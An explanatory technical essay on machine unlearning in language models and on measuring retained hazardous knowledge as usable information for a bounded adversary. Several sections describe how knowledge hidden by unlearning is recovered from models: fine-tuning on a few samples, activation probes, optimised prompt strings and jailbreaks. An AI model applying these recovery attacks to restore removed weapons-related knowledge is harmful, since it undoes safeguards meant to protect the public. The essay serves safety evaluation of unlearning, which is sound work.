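# Measuring what an unlearned language model still knows as information a bounded adversary can use

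## Unlearning, and the difference between hidden and removed knowledge

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has some target knowledge but keeps its other abilities. The field grew out of privacy concerns. Data-protection laws in the European Union and California give people a right to demand the deletion of their personal data, but a trained model has no separate record for each person to delete. The sure remedy is to retrain the model without the data, but this is usually too expensive for a large language model. Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper ways to alter the existing model.

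Language models gave unlearning a second purpose, safety. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from a very large collection of text, which includes material on dangerous pathogens and on breaking into computer systems. In 2025 several developers warned that their models might be close to giving real help with weapons. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) collects some of these warnings. Google DeepMind expected that revised versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro could reach the company's threshold for harmful help to novices within months. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic scientific education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

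The usual safeguard is to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. This leaves the knowledge in the model, and people keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get around the refusals. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues for unlearning on the grounds that a jailbreak cannot extract knowledge the model does not have.

The need to remove hazardous knowledge is most pressing when a developer publishes the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can filter inputs and outputs and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Once the weights are public, anyone can copy them, strip out the safeguards and train the model further, and nobody can recall the copies. One option is to filter hazardous text out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues did this for models of 6.9 billion parameters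 and found that it worked well, with the filtering taking less than 1% of the computation. But this approach requires training from scratch, so it can't remove knowledge from a model already trained on the text.

### The models and the question sets

Any study of unlearning involves at least two models, and ideally three. The original model is the one before unlearning, which Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, call the base model. The unlearned model is the result of the unlearning procedure. The retain model is trained from scratch on the retain set (the material the model should keep) and never on the forget set (the material it should lose). It is the standard for complete removal because it shows how a model behaves when it has never been trained on the facts. Training a large retain model is expensive, so people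 want to avoid it.

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to produce a retain model, one trained without the data to be forgotten, with little training. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 200 fictitious authors, with twenty question-and-answer pairs for each. They then fine-tuned (further trained) an existing model on all 4,000 pairs and set the task of making it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the existing model cannot have read about these authors before, a retain model requires only a separate round of fine-tuning on the authors who are not to be forgotten. Maini and colleagues tested statistically whether the unlearned model and the retain model respond differently to questions about the forgotten authors. On the smallest forget set, none of the four simple methods they tried produced a model that passed. On the larger sets, the models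 that came close to passing were no longer usable for anything else. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the field's de facto testbed.

Hazardous knowledge needs a different kind of test, and most studies use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li and colleagues built. It consists of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, written by specialists at a cost of more than $200,000. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, because a public list of dangerous questions would itself be hazardous. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive and found that one model scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is some evidence that the proxy tracks dangerous knowledge. A high score does not make a model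 dangerous, since building a weapon takes much more than facts.

A model that knows no biology could still score far above chance on the biology part of WMDP by exploiting patterns in the answer options. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on that part. Blind guessing scores 25%, which studies usually treat as the score of a model that knows nothing.

### How the unlearning methods work

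At each point in a text, a model gives a probability to every possible next token. The log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, and training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower this loss. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, instead adjusts the weights to raise the loss on the forget set, making the unwanted text less probable. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage to the model's other knowledge.

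Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because log loss grows without limit as a probability shrinks towards zero. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) showed in *Negative Preference Optimization* that, in a simple case, gradient ascent changes the weights about as strongly after the model has lost a fact as before. In their TOFU runs, the model's general usefulness quickly fell to zero and its answers turned to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

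Their own method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), adapts a technique that trains chatbots on pairs of answers, one preferred and one dispreferred. NPO uses the forget-set answers as the dispreferred ones and has no preferred ones. Let r be the probability that the current model gives a forget-set answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The loss is (2/β) log(1 + r^β), where β is a setting that the developer chooses. At the start, r equals 1. As the answer becomes less probable, r and the loss both fall towards 0, and the loss cannot go below 0. Each step is a gradient-ascent step multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β), a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the model forgets.

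Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, objected to using the original model as a reference. The original model has memorised some answers strongly and others hardly at all, and NPO may keep pushing down the weakly memorised ones when it should focus on others. Their variant, SimNPO, leaves the original model out of the formula. It replaces r with the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, which also stops the answer's length from distorting the result. However, nothing in the forget loss now keeps the model near its starting point. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports a severe drop in general ability under SimNPO even with an added loss on the retain set, whereas *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) presents the method as needing no retain loss.

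These methods all work on the model's output, whereas representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published together with WMDP, works on its activations. Activations are the vectors of numbers that pass between a language model's layers. Each layer takes in one long vector per token and outputs a new one for the next layer, and the last vectors determine the probabilities of the next token.

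RMU uses one layer, usually an early one, and a fixed random direction. It trains the model to push that layer's activations towards a large vector in this direction on hazardous text, and to keep them as they were in the original model on harmless text from Wikipedia. For biology, the hazardous text consists of research papers, not the WMDP questions themselves. Training updates only the chosen layer and the two before it. On hazardous text, the later layers then receive vectors that they cannot process properly. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) argues on theoretical grounds that this lowers the model's confidence in the tokens it generates, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers.

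Erasure of language memory (ELM) is designed to remove knowledge without making the model produce nonsense. It was introduced by Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, and it uses the fact that a model continues a text differently when the text is presented as an expert's rather than a novice's. ELM compares the probabilities of each possible next token in the two cases, raises the probability of tokens that a novice would favour, lowers that of tokens that an expert would favour, and trains the model to match the adjusted probabilities. The training changes only small add-on matrices in the early layers, and a further loss preserves the model's behaviour on other text. On Zephyr-7B, a small open model used in many of these studies, ELM and RMU lowered the WMDP biology score about equally, to 29.7% and 30.5%. ELM's text on the erased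 topics was much more natural as measured by a second language model, with a perplexity (a measure of how surprising a text is) of 10.9 against 24.8 for RMU. On two versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, RMU's text had the lower perplexity, but RMU had also removed much less knowledge.

### A score at chance

RMU became well known for cutting Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, while the model's score on a broad general-knowledge exam fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. After RMU, the model is practically guessing on the biology questions. This score is consistent with the facts being gone. It is also consistent with the facts remaining in layers that RMU never altered, with the scrambled activations keeping them from reaching the output, or with the model working out the right answer internally and then failing to give it. Li and colleagues acknowledged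 that because their method changes three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

We can measure how much knowledge remains in bits. Suppose a question has four options, each equally likely to be right. Someone who knows nothing about it needs two yes-or-no answers to find the right option. The first narrows the four options to two, and the second picks between those two. The uncertainty is therefore 2 bits. This measure of uncertainty is called entropy, and its formula is H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), where Y is the right answer and the sum runs over the options. With four options at probability 1/4 each, this gives log₂ 4 = 2.

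Log loss, with logarithms to base 2, measures a model's answer on the same scale. A model that gives the right option a probability of 1/4 has a loss of 2 bits, which is no better than guessing among four options. At a probability of 1/2 the loss is 1 bit, and at certainty it is zero. A confidently wrong model has a higher loss than one that guesses. If it gives the right option a probability of 1%, its loss is 6.6 bits. Accuracy doesn't capture these differences, because it depends only on which option gets the highest probability. A model that always puts 28% on the right option and 24% on each of the other three gets every question right, although its loss is still 1.84 bits.

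Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. It is the entropy of the answer Y minus the average entropy that remains after seeing the evidence X: I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X). A reliable hint that rules out two of the four options carries 1 bit. Mutual information is useful here because it does not depend on the evidence being in a convenient form. Suppose a model answers A when A is right, C when B is right, D when C is right and B when D is right. If the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters, the model scores exactly 25%, but its output carries the full 2 bits, and anyone who learns the pattern can recover every answer.

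### Hidden and removed

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger use mutual information to define removal. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the right answer, or in 1949. In a world where the answer was 1949, developers could train and unlearn a model in the same way. If unlearning removed the fact, the weights in the two worlds would differ only by random variation between training runs. The condition is I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where θ is the weights before unlearning, U is the unlearning procedure and Y is the answer. Knowledge is hidden when the model no longer shows it but the mutual information is above zero.

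The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from the model's other knowledge. A model can infer from general knowledge that the organisation is not a million years old, and no unlearning method should have to remove that. Nobody can compute the quantity directly for a large model, because it refers to weights from a training history that never took place, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by experiment.

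Mutual information also does not account for the effort needed to extract a fact, which is a more serious problem for grading. A fact that would take a thousand years to decode from the weights counts exactly as much as one the model gives when first asked. These cases are very different for someone deciding whether to publish a model. Usable information is meant to distinguish them by counting only the bits that an observer with limited means can extract.

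### What an observer can reach

How much an observer can extract depends first on access. An observer with prompt-only access can type text and read the reply, sometimes with token probabilities. Ordinary customers of a commercial model have this level of access, and Li and colleagues had it in mind when they measured accuracy on WMDP.

An observer with access to activations can run the model on a question and read its internal vectors. The standard tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as the letter of the right answer, from the activations at one layer. If a probe finds the right answer when the model's reply is wrong, the activations contained information that did not reach the output. Li and colleagues trained linear probes on half of the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better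 than chance at every layer of the RMU models, so the researchers concluded that RMU does more than mask the knowledge.

An observer with access to the weights can change the model as well as read it, by training it further or editing parts of it. Anyone who downloads an open model has this access and the other two kinds. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers gives them some ability to change it without giving them the weights.

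Deeb and Roger do not accept the conclusion Li and colleagues drew from their probes. A probe reads what the model computes on a given question, and a fact can be stored in the weights without appearing in that computation. Deeb and Roger point out that probes fail on RMU models from which a skilled jailbreaker can still extract answers. Results from further training also suggest that knowledge can remain hidden in the weights. Feng and colleagues cite an RMU model whose score on the WMDP biology questions rose from 29.9% to 62.4% after fine-tuning on five samples from the retain set, compared with 64.4% for the original model.

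More access also gives an observer more ways to add knowledge to the model, and Feng and colleagues argue that even a prompt could do so. An earlier study used an automated search to find a string of 100 tokens that, placed before each question, raised an unlearned model's score on WMDP biology to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues estimate that reaching this score on fewer than 1,300 questions, at 2 bits each, takes about 1,430 bits. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits, so it could in principle have carried the answers itself. The calculation doesn't show that it did, especially since the search used fewer than ten questions, but it does mean that a recovered answer is not necessarily one the model had kept.

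## Information defined for an observer with limited means

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined usable information by first fixing what the observer can do. Their opening example is a set of intercepted messages that contain an opponent's encrypted plans. The mutual information between the messages and the plans is high because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but the messages are useless to an observer who cannot.

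### Predictive families and V-information

Xu and colleagues represent an observer by the set of predictors it can use, which they call a predictive family, V. A predictor f takes evidence x and returns a probability for each possible value of the target y. It also returns probabilities when it gets no evidence, written ∅. One family might consist of all linear classifiers that read a certain layer's activations, and another of all neural networks of a certain size.

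The observer's uncertainty is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in the family can reach. This is the V-entropy, which has one value with the evidence and one without it:

H_V(Y | X) = inf E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

H_V(Y) = inf E[−log₂ f[∅](y)]

E is the average over the data, and inf is the lowest value over all predictors f in V. V-information, or usable information, is I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

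The choice of family can change the V-information a great deal. The model described earlier answered A, C, D and B when the right answers were A, B, C and D. One observer can only ignore the model's letter or take it at face value, giving it some probability q and dividing the rest equally among the other three letters. The letter is right a quarter of the time, so the best q is 1/4, the loss stays at 2 bits and the V-information is zero. A second observer can also relabel the letters. One of the 24 possible relabellings makes every answer right, so this observer's loss falls to zero and the V-information is the full 2 bits.

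A predictive family V has to meet one condition, which Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. The observer must be free to ignore the evidence, so if some predictor in V can output a certain set of probabilities, V must also contain a predictor that outputs those probabilities whatever the evidence. Without this condition, useless evidence could make predictions worse. Suppose an observer guesses evenly among four options when it has no evidence, but must put 99% on whichever option the evidence points to. If the evidence points to options at random, the observer's loss rises from 2 bits to about 6.2, and the V-information is −4.2 bits. Optional ignorance guarantees that V-information is never negative, and that it is zero when the evidence is independent of the target. A linear probe meets the condition because its weights on the activations can all be zero.

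Two familiar quantities are special cases of V-information. If V contains every possible function, the best predictor gives each answer its true probability given the evidence, and V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. The other quantity is the coefficient of determination, R², the share of a number's variance that a linear regression explains. If the target Y is a number and every predictor outputs a bell curve with variance 1/2 whose centre is a linear function of the evidence, the log loss is the squared distance from the centre to the true value, plus a constant. Without evidence, the lowest possible average squared distance is the variance of Y. With evidence, it is the variance that the regression leaves unexplained. V-information is the difference between the two, which is R² multiplied by the variance of Y.

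*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) objects that this last quantity depends on the units. Measuring a length in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the quantity by 10,000, although the evidence is no more informative. The V-information of a linear regression is therefore not a number of bits that can be compared across targets. Answers to multiple-choice questions have no units, so the problem does not affect them.

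### How computation creates usable information

In Shannon's theory, no computation on the evidence can increase its mutual information with the target. This is the data processing inequality, I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y) for any function t. V-information can violate it. Xu and colleagues give the example of a text and its encrypted version under RSA, a widely used cipher, with a public encryption key. Anyone with unlimited computation could work out either version from the other, so both have the same mutual information with the topic of the text. For a family of ordinary language-processing models, the encrypted version carries almost no usable information about the topic. Decrypting it raises the V-information, even though decryption only transforms data the observer already had.

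Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) argues that it is not one, because processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. The mathematics is the same either way, but the second description is more helpful for unlearning. If processing a model's activations raises the usable information about an answer from zero to 2 bits without adding outside facts, then the answer was already in the activations.

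The same reasoning explains why probes can find more in a later layer than in an earlier one. Each layer computes on the output of the layer before, and may put a fact into a form that a linear classifier can read. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) use V-information to compare the activations of different networks, and point out that two sets of activations that look different to a rigid observer can look identical to a more flexible one. They also use a conditional version, I_V(Z → Y | W) = H_V(Y | W) − H_V(Y | Z, W). If W is the text of a question and Z is the model's activations, this measures only what the activations add to what the observer could work out from the text.

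### Estimating V-information from a sample

Limiting the observer also makes the measure practical. Mutual information is hard to estimate for data with many dimensions. Xu and colleagues note that one common estimator cannot return a value above the logarithm of its batch size, and that the variance of another grows at least exponentially with the quantity it estimates. V-information can be estimated with ordinary training. In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) train one predictor with the evidence and another with an empty input. The difference between their losses on held-out examples is the estimate.

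Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error that comes from having only N examples. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the estimate differs from the true V-information by no more than

4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

where B is the largest size that any log-probability can have. R is the Rademacher complexity of the family, a measure of how well its predictors can fit pure noise in a sample of that size. Both terms typically shrink in proportion to 1/√N, and R is larger for richer families.

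This guarantee is weak at the dataset sizes common in unlearning research. The biology part of WMDP, for example, has about 1,300 questions. If predictors give every option a probability of at least 1%, B is 6.6 bits. At 95% confidence, the second term alone is then 1.0 bit, half the 2-bit maximum for a four-choice question. Reducing it to 0.1 bits would take 130,000 questions. The bound covers the worst case, and actual errors are usually smaller.

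The bound also assumes that the researcher has found the best predictor in the family. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), who measure how much usable information online shop listings give to AI agents, acknowledge in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* that nothing guarantees this for a family as large as a language model. If training stops short of the best predictor that uses the evidence, the trained predictor's loss is too high and the estimate of V-information is too low. A low estimate for an unlearned model may therefore reflect a badly trained probe. The bound also does not apply if the questions an attacker cares about come from a different distribution than the test questions.

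Observers outside the family may extract more information, as Xu and colleagues found in an experiment that resembles unlearning. Some methods for making automated decisions fairer alter a person's data so that an adversary network can no longer predict a sensitive attribute such as race or gender. Xu and colleagues used several kinds of network to attack such data on three standard datasets. The protection worked well against the kind used in training, but other kinds usually extracted more. Similarly, even if V-information is low for linear probes, a different observer may still find the answers.

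V-information can also be high while the system under study performs badly, because it depends on the best predictor in the family rather than the one the system uses. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu, 2026) contrasts two systems that have the same one bit of usable information, although one never errs and the other errs half the time. An unlearned model is like the second system if it answers at chance while a probe can read the right answers from its activations.

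### What a stronger observer gains

Adding predictors to a family never raises its V-entropy, with or without the evidence, because the old predictors are still available. V-information is the V-entropy without the evidence minus the V-entropy with it, so it falls if the added predictors lower the first by more than the second.

Suppose the right answer to a quiz question is A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth of the time each. A limited observer can read evidence that reveals the right letter, but its only other options are to give all four letters equal probability or to put all the probability on one. Without the evidence, its best choice is equal probabilities, which give a loss of 2 bits. With the evidence, its loss is zero, so it gains 2 bits. If the observer can also match the letter frequencies, its loss without the evidence falls to 1.75 bits, and its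 loss with the evidence is still zero. The V-information therefore falls from 2 bits to 1.75, although the observer is strictly more capable. The limited observer's 2 bits also exceed the mutual information, which is 1.75 bits.

A stronger observer is therefore certain to have at least as much V-information only if its best guess without the evidence is no better than the weaker observer's. Ethayarajh and colleagues meet this condition by assuming that both families can match the frequencies of the answers. With four equally frequent letters, any family that includes the even guess starts from 2 bits of uncertainty, so V-information never falls as the family grows. A grade of recoverability needs this property because otherwise an attacker with more resources could appear to recover less.

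### Usable information in a single answer

An average over a thousand questions can conceal the pattern that matters most. If 10 questions in every 100 carry 2 bits each and the rest carry nothing, the average is 0.2 bits, exactly as if every question carried a faint trace. In the first case the model still has a tenth of the facts intact. Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced pointwise V-information (PVI) to tell such cases apart. For evidence x and right answer y, it is

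PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y)

where g is the family's best predictor without the evidence and g′ its best predictor with it. Averaged over all the data, PVI equals V-information.

If the observer gives the right answer a probability of 25% without the evidence and 90% with it, the PVI is 1.85 bits. If the evidence instead lowers the probability to 1%, the PVI is −4.64 bits, and the observer would have done better on this question by ignoring the evidence. PVI can be negative for a single question, although V-information is never negative.

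Ethayarajh and colleagues measured PVI on three language datasets, two for judging whether one sentence follows from another and one for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Predictions began to go wrong at a PVI of about 0.5 bits in all three, and some of the examples with the lowest PVI were mislabelled. The correlation between different models' PVI values was above 0.80 for one of the sentence-pair datasets, but between 0.40 and 0.65 for the grammar dataset. An example's PVI also depends on the distribution it comes from, because g and g′ are the best predictors for that whole distribution. For the same reason, the average PVI of a subset of questions, such as those on a single pathogen, is not the V-information of that subset.

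### Limiting time instead of naming a family

V-entropy assumes that the observer already has the best predictor in the family, and it leaves out the cost of finding that predictor. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, object that the best predictor may be one that only unlimited data or computation could produce. Their alternative limits running time. They consider all programs that, within T steps, can compute the probability of any given data and can also generate data with those probabilities. From these they choose the program P* that minimises

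|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits. The second term, evaluated for P*, is the time-bounded entropy H_T(X), the part of the data that the observer cannot predict. The length of P* is the epiplexity S_T(X), the amount of structure that the observer can learn from the data.

Pseudorandom generators show how time-bounded entropy differs from Shannon entropy. Such a generator is a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random one. If the seed has k bits and the string has n, the string's Shannon entropy is at most k bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that its time-bounded entropy is almost n bits for an observer limited to polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data). Its epiplexity is close to a small constant, because there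 is nothing for this observer to learn.

Other data contain structure as well as apparent randomness. In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues applied a simple fixed rule 48 times to a row of 64 cells, each on or off, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. With one rule, the models soon predicted the result perfectly, so entropy and epiplexity were both low. With another, they made no progress, so entropy was high and there was almost no epiplexity. A third rule gave moderate entropy and high epiplexity, and the models kept improving with more computation.

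Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks instead and estimate epiplexity from the training run. Their simpler estimate is the area between the training loss curve and the final loss, and it rests on a heuristic argument. A more rigorous method, in which one network learns from data that another generates, typically takes 2 to 10 times as long. The two methods rank datasets similarly. In both, the time limit covers training the network as well as using it.

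Time-bounded entropy also has a conditional version, H_T(Y | X). If X is what an attacker can read from an unlearned model and Y is the set of right answers, H_T(Y | X) is the uncertainty left after T steps of work, and S_T(Y | X) is the length of the program that reads X. Counting the program's length prevents an observer from getting credit for a program that already contains the answers, an idea also behind description-length probing. But it also makes the result depend on the number of questions. On 1,300 four-choice questions, reading every answer correctly saves 2,600 bits compared with guessing. If the shortest program that can read the answers is more than 2,600 bits longer than one that guesses, the minimisation selects the guessing program, and the time-bounded entropy stays at 2 bits per question even though the answers could be read within T steps. V-information does not penalise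 program length.

More time also has less predictable effects here than a larger family has on V-entropy. It can never increase the sum of epiplexity and time-bounded entropy, but it can shift bits from one to the other. In an experiment on a rule like those above, epiplexity first grew with computation, then dropped abruptly once the models had enough compute to simulate the rule step by step, which takes only a short program.

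### Computational entropy in cryptography

Cryptographers have measured entropy relative to limited observers since the 1980s. *A Convex Analysis Approach to Computational Entropy* (2013) distinguishes three approaches, based on how far an efficient program can compress the data, how well it can guess them, and whether it can tell them apart from data with more entropy. The best-known definition, HILL pseudoentropy, named after the initials of its four inventors, takes the third approach. *Computational relative entropy* (2025) defines a distribution as having at least k bits of pseudoentropy if no efficient test can tell it apart from some distribution that really has k bits of entropy.

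These definitions can disagree about the same data. *Fully Quantum Computational Entropies* (2025) compares HILL pseudoentropy with a guessing-based measure on the output of a pseudorandom generator with a short seed. The HILL pseudoentropy is high because the output passes every efficient test for randomness. The guessing measure is much lower because an adversary can guess the seed and run the generator. Time-bounded entropy agrees with HILL in this case. So even for an observer of fixed power, the number of bits depends on whether the task is to predict, to guess outright or to tell two sources apart.

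For prediction, the cryptographers' pseudoentropy is closely related to V-entropy. *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) defines the V-entropy gap as the V-entropy minus the Shannon entropy. This gap is the extra uncertainty caused by the observer's limits, and it equals the smallest KL divergence (the average extra log loss from using the wrong probabilities) between the true distribution and any predictor in V. A 2012 theorem by Vadhan and Zheng, which Hu and Vadhan (2025) build on in *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy*, covers the case where V consists of all efficient predictors and the target is short, such as the letter of an answer. In that case, the smallest divergence equals the pseudoentropy gap, the number of bits by which the target's apparent randomness to efficient observers exceeds its true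 randomness. The V-entropy is therefore the entropy that the answer appears to have to those observers. For example, if an answer letter is securely encrypted, an observer with unlimited computation has no uncertainty about it, while every efficient observer has practically 2 bits.

Two papers from October 2026 extend this connection to models that generate text token by token. In *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) prove that an efficient next-token predictor can reach a given log loss if and only if an efficient compressor can reach the same average length, to within 2 bits, while keeping its outputs in the same alphabetical order as its inputs. Without the condition on order, the equivalence fails if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse and which most cryptographers believe exist. An efficient program could then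 compress some data perfectly, but every efficient next-token predictor would have an excess loss that grows in proportion to the length of the data. In *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) observe that such a gap remains even if developers can train and select their model without restriction.

A cryptographic guarantee covers every efficient observer at once, but it depends on a problem believed to be hard. None of the unlearning methods described so far relies on such a problem. Gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and ELM all adjust weights until some loss is low, which gives no reason to think the change is hard to undo. Researchers therefore have to establish the V-information for an unlearned model by experiment, one family of observers at a time.

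### From accuracy to bits

Most unlearning studies report accuracy, so comparing them in bits requires a conversion. Suppose an observer sees which of four options a predictor chose, and knows only that the choice is right with probability p. The observer gives the chosen option a probability of p and each of the others (1 − p)/3. The average log loss is then

h(p) + (1 − p) log₂ 3

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the binary entropy. The first term is the uncertainty about whether the choice is right, and the second is the uncertainty about which of the other three options is right if it is not. If the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters, the observer starts from 2 bits, so the predictor secures 2 − h(p) − (1 − p) log₂ 3 bits per question.

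| Accuracy | Bits per question |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0 |
| 33% | 0.02 |
| 48% | 0.18 |
| 67% | 0.56 |
| 100% | 2 |

Near chance, the number of bits grows roughly with the square of the distance from 25%, so the first few points of accuracy above chance add very little information. On 1,300 questions, the standard error of an accuracy near chance is about 1.2 percentage points, so a score of 33% is clearly better than guessing, even though it represents only 0.02 bits per question. On the WMDP biology questions, RMU reduces Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 63.7% to 31.2%, which corresponds to a fall from 0.48 bits to 0.01.

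The conversion assumes the predictor's errors are spread evenly over the three remaining options. If the errors follow a pattern, as in the model with the scrambled letters, an observer who knows the pattern can gain more information.

It also assumes that the probability given to the chosen option matches how often the choice is right, and that this probability is the same for every question. If a predictor is certain and correct on 56 questions out of 100 and guesses on the other 44, its expected accuracy is 67%, but an observer who can see which answers are certain gains 1.12 bits per question, twice the figure in the table. Miscalibration can instead reduce the information. A predictor that is right 67% of the time but always gives its choice a probability of 99% has a loss of 2.7 bits, which is worse than guessing, until someone corrects its probabilities. Ethayarajh and colleagues saw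 a milder version of this when they trained four language models for too long on one of their tasks. By the tenth pass through the data, V-information was at its lowest for all four, while accuracy had fallen only slightly from its peak.

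## Choosing the adversary, the target and the baseline

A figure such as 0.4 bits of retained hazardous knowledge per question is meaningful only if the researcher specifies what the bits are about, who is extracting them, and how much the same adversary could extract from a model that never had the knowledge. Researchers have published most parts of such a measure, but nobody appears to have combined them for unlearned models.

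### What the bits are about

Much privacy research targets membership, which is whether a particular text was in the training data. The answer is yes or no, so it carries at most 1 bit per text. Membership is a suitable target for someone who wants their own records deleted, but Deeb and Roger argue that it is the wrong target for preventing misuse. A model that never saw one paper on a pathogen may have learned the same facts from ten others. A model's response to a text can also reveal that the text was in the training data even if nobody can extract a fact from the model.

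Another target is the right answer to a question, given the activations the model computes while reading it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) derives an upper bound on the information about the answer in the model's output, and a lower bound on the information about it in the activations. Developers can make the upper bound very small by changing only the final stage, which turns activations into text. The lower bound depends only on the earlier layers and stays above zero regardless of the final stage.

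Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, reach a similar conclusion with a construction that works on any model. They widen the model's hidden layer to hold all the features of the original model, and connect these added features to the output with weights of zero. The outputs stay the same on every input, yet a linear probe can recover everything it could recover from the original. So no score computed from outputs alone can show that the activations are free of the knowledge.

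V-information directly fits the target of a fact's value given the activations, with the activations as the evidence and a set of questions supplying the probabilities. However, this measure misses facts that are in the weights but not in the activations, as Deeb and Roger pointed out about probes. For open models, the most relevant target is therefore the value of a fact given the weights.

### One model and one true answer

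Deeb and Roger's condition for removal, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, uses this last target. In their example of the World Health Organization's founding year, Y has 1 bit of entropy if 1948 and 1949 start out equally likely. Someone who could read the weights perfectly would gain the whole bit before unlearning and nothing after complete unlearning. If the unlearned weights still allowed a correct guess 90% of the time, whichever year was right, at least 0.53 bits would remain.

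In practice, there is one trained model and one true answer. The organisation was founded in 1948, so Y is fixed, and its entropy and its mutual information with anything else are both zero. Taken literally, the condition would hold even for a model that gives the year on request. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) met the same obstacle when measuring memorisation in *How much do language models memorize?*, because they had only one dataset and one trained model, and entropy can't be measured from a single sample.

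One remedy is to carry out the imagined retrainings by drawing the fact at random, training a model on it, unlearning it, and repeating the process many times. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, do this with membership as the target. In each run they choose at random which batches of data to train on and then unlearn, and an auditor tries to guess the choice from the unlearned model. This was practical for an image dataset and Shakespeare's text, but repeating the training of a large language model with a different founding date each time would take too much compute.

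Deeb and Roger instead spread the probability over many facts. The developer lists facts that are independent, so that knowing all but one of them, together with the rest of the training data, does not help anyone guess the last. A random split divides them into a set T, which the attacker receives, and a set V, which the attacker tries to recover using T and the weights. (This V is a set of facts, not a predictive family.) The best unlearning procedure is

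U* = argmin_U max_A E[Accuracy_V(A_T(U(θ)))]

where A ranges over attacks that use T, and E averages over random splits. The developer picks the procedure that leaves the strongest attack with the lowest accuracy. Because T says nothing about the held-out facts, any that the attacker recovers must have come from the weights. Fine-tuning on T recovered most of the lost accuracy in their experiments.

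The original condition takes the probability over many possible sets of weights for a single question. The split instead fixes the weights and takes the probability over many questions. The result is an average, so it can't certify that any particular fact is gone.

### From accuracy to usable information

Deeb and Roger report accuracy. To express their test in usable information, we need a further step, which does not seem to have been published. The weights are the same for every question, so they cannot serve as evidence that varies with the answer. But they can determine which predictors the adversary is able to build. Let V(θ, b) be the family of predictors that an adversary with resources b can build from weights θ, let Q be a question drawn at random and let Y be its answer. The recoverable knowledge is then

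K(θ, b) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Q), with V = V(θ, b)

Finzi and colleagues provide a precedent for treating the weights as a fixed string given to the observer. They define time-bounded entropy given such a string, which can be a trained model. A constant gives no information in Shannon's theory, but it can spare a limited observer a long program or computation. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) also restricts the observer to a chosen family when it estimates what an unlearned model retains.

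The family V(θ, b) must contain only predictors that the adversary can build without seeing the held-out answers. Otherwise, because each question has one right answer, the family could include a predictor with all the answers written into it, which would have zero loss without using the model. A researcher can describe the adversary by its access, compute, data and prior knowledge.

An adversary may be able to prompt the model, read its activations or access its weights. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (Yan, Liu and Jiang, 2025) similarly distinguishes black-box attackers, who can only query the model, from white-box attackers, who can see inside it.

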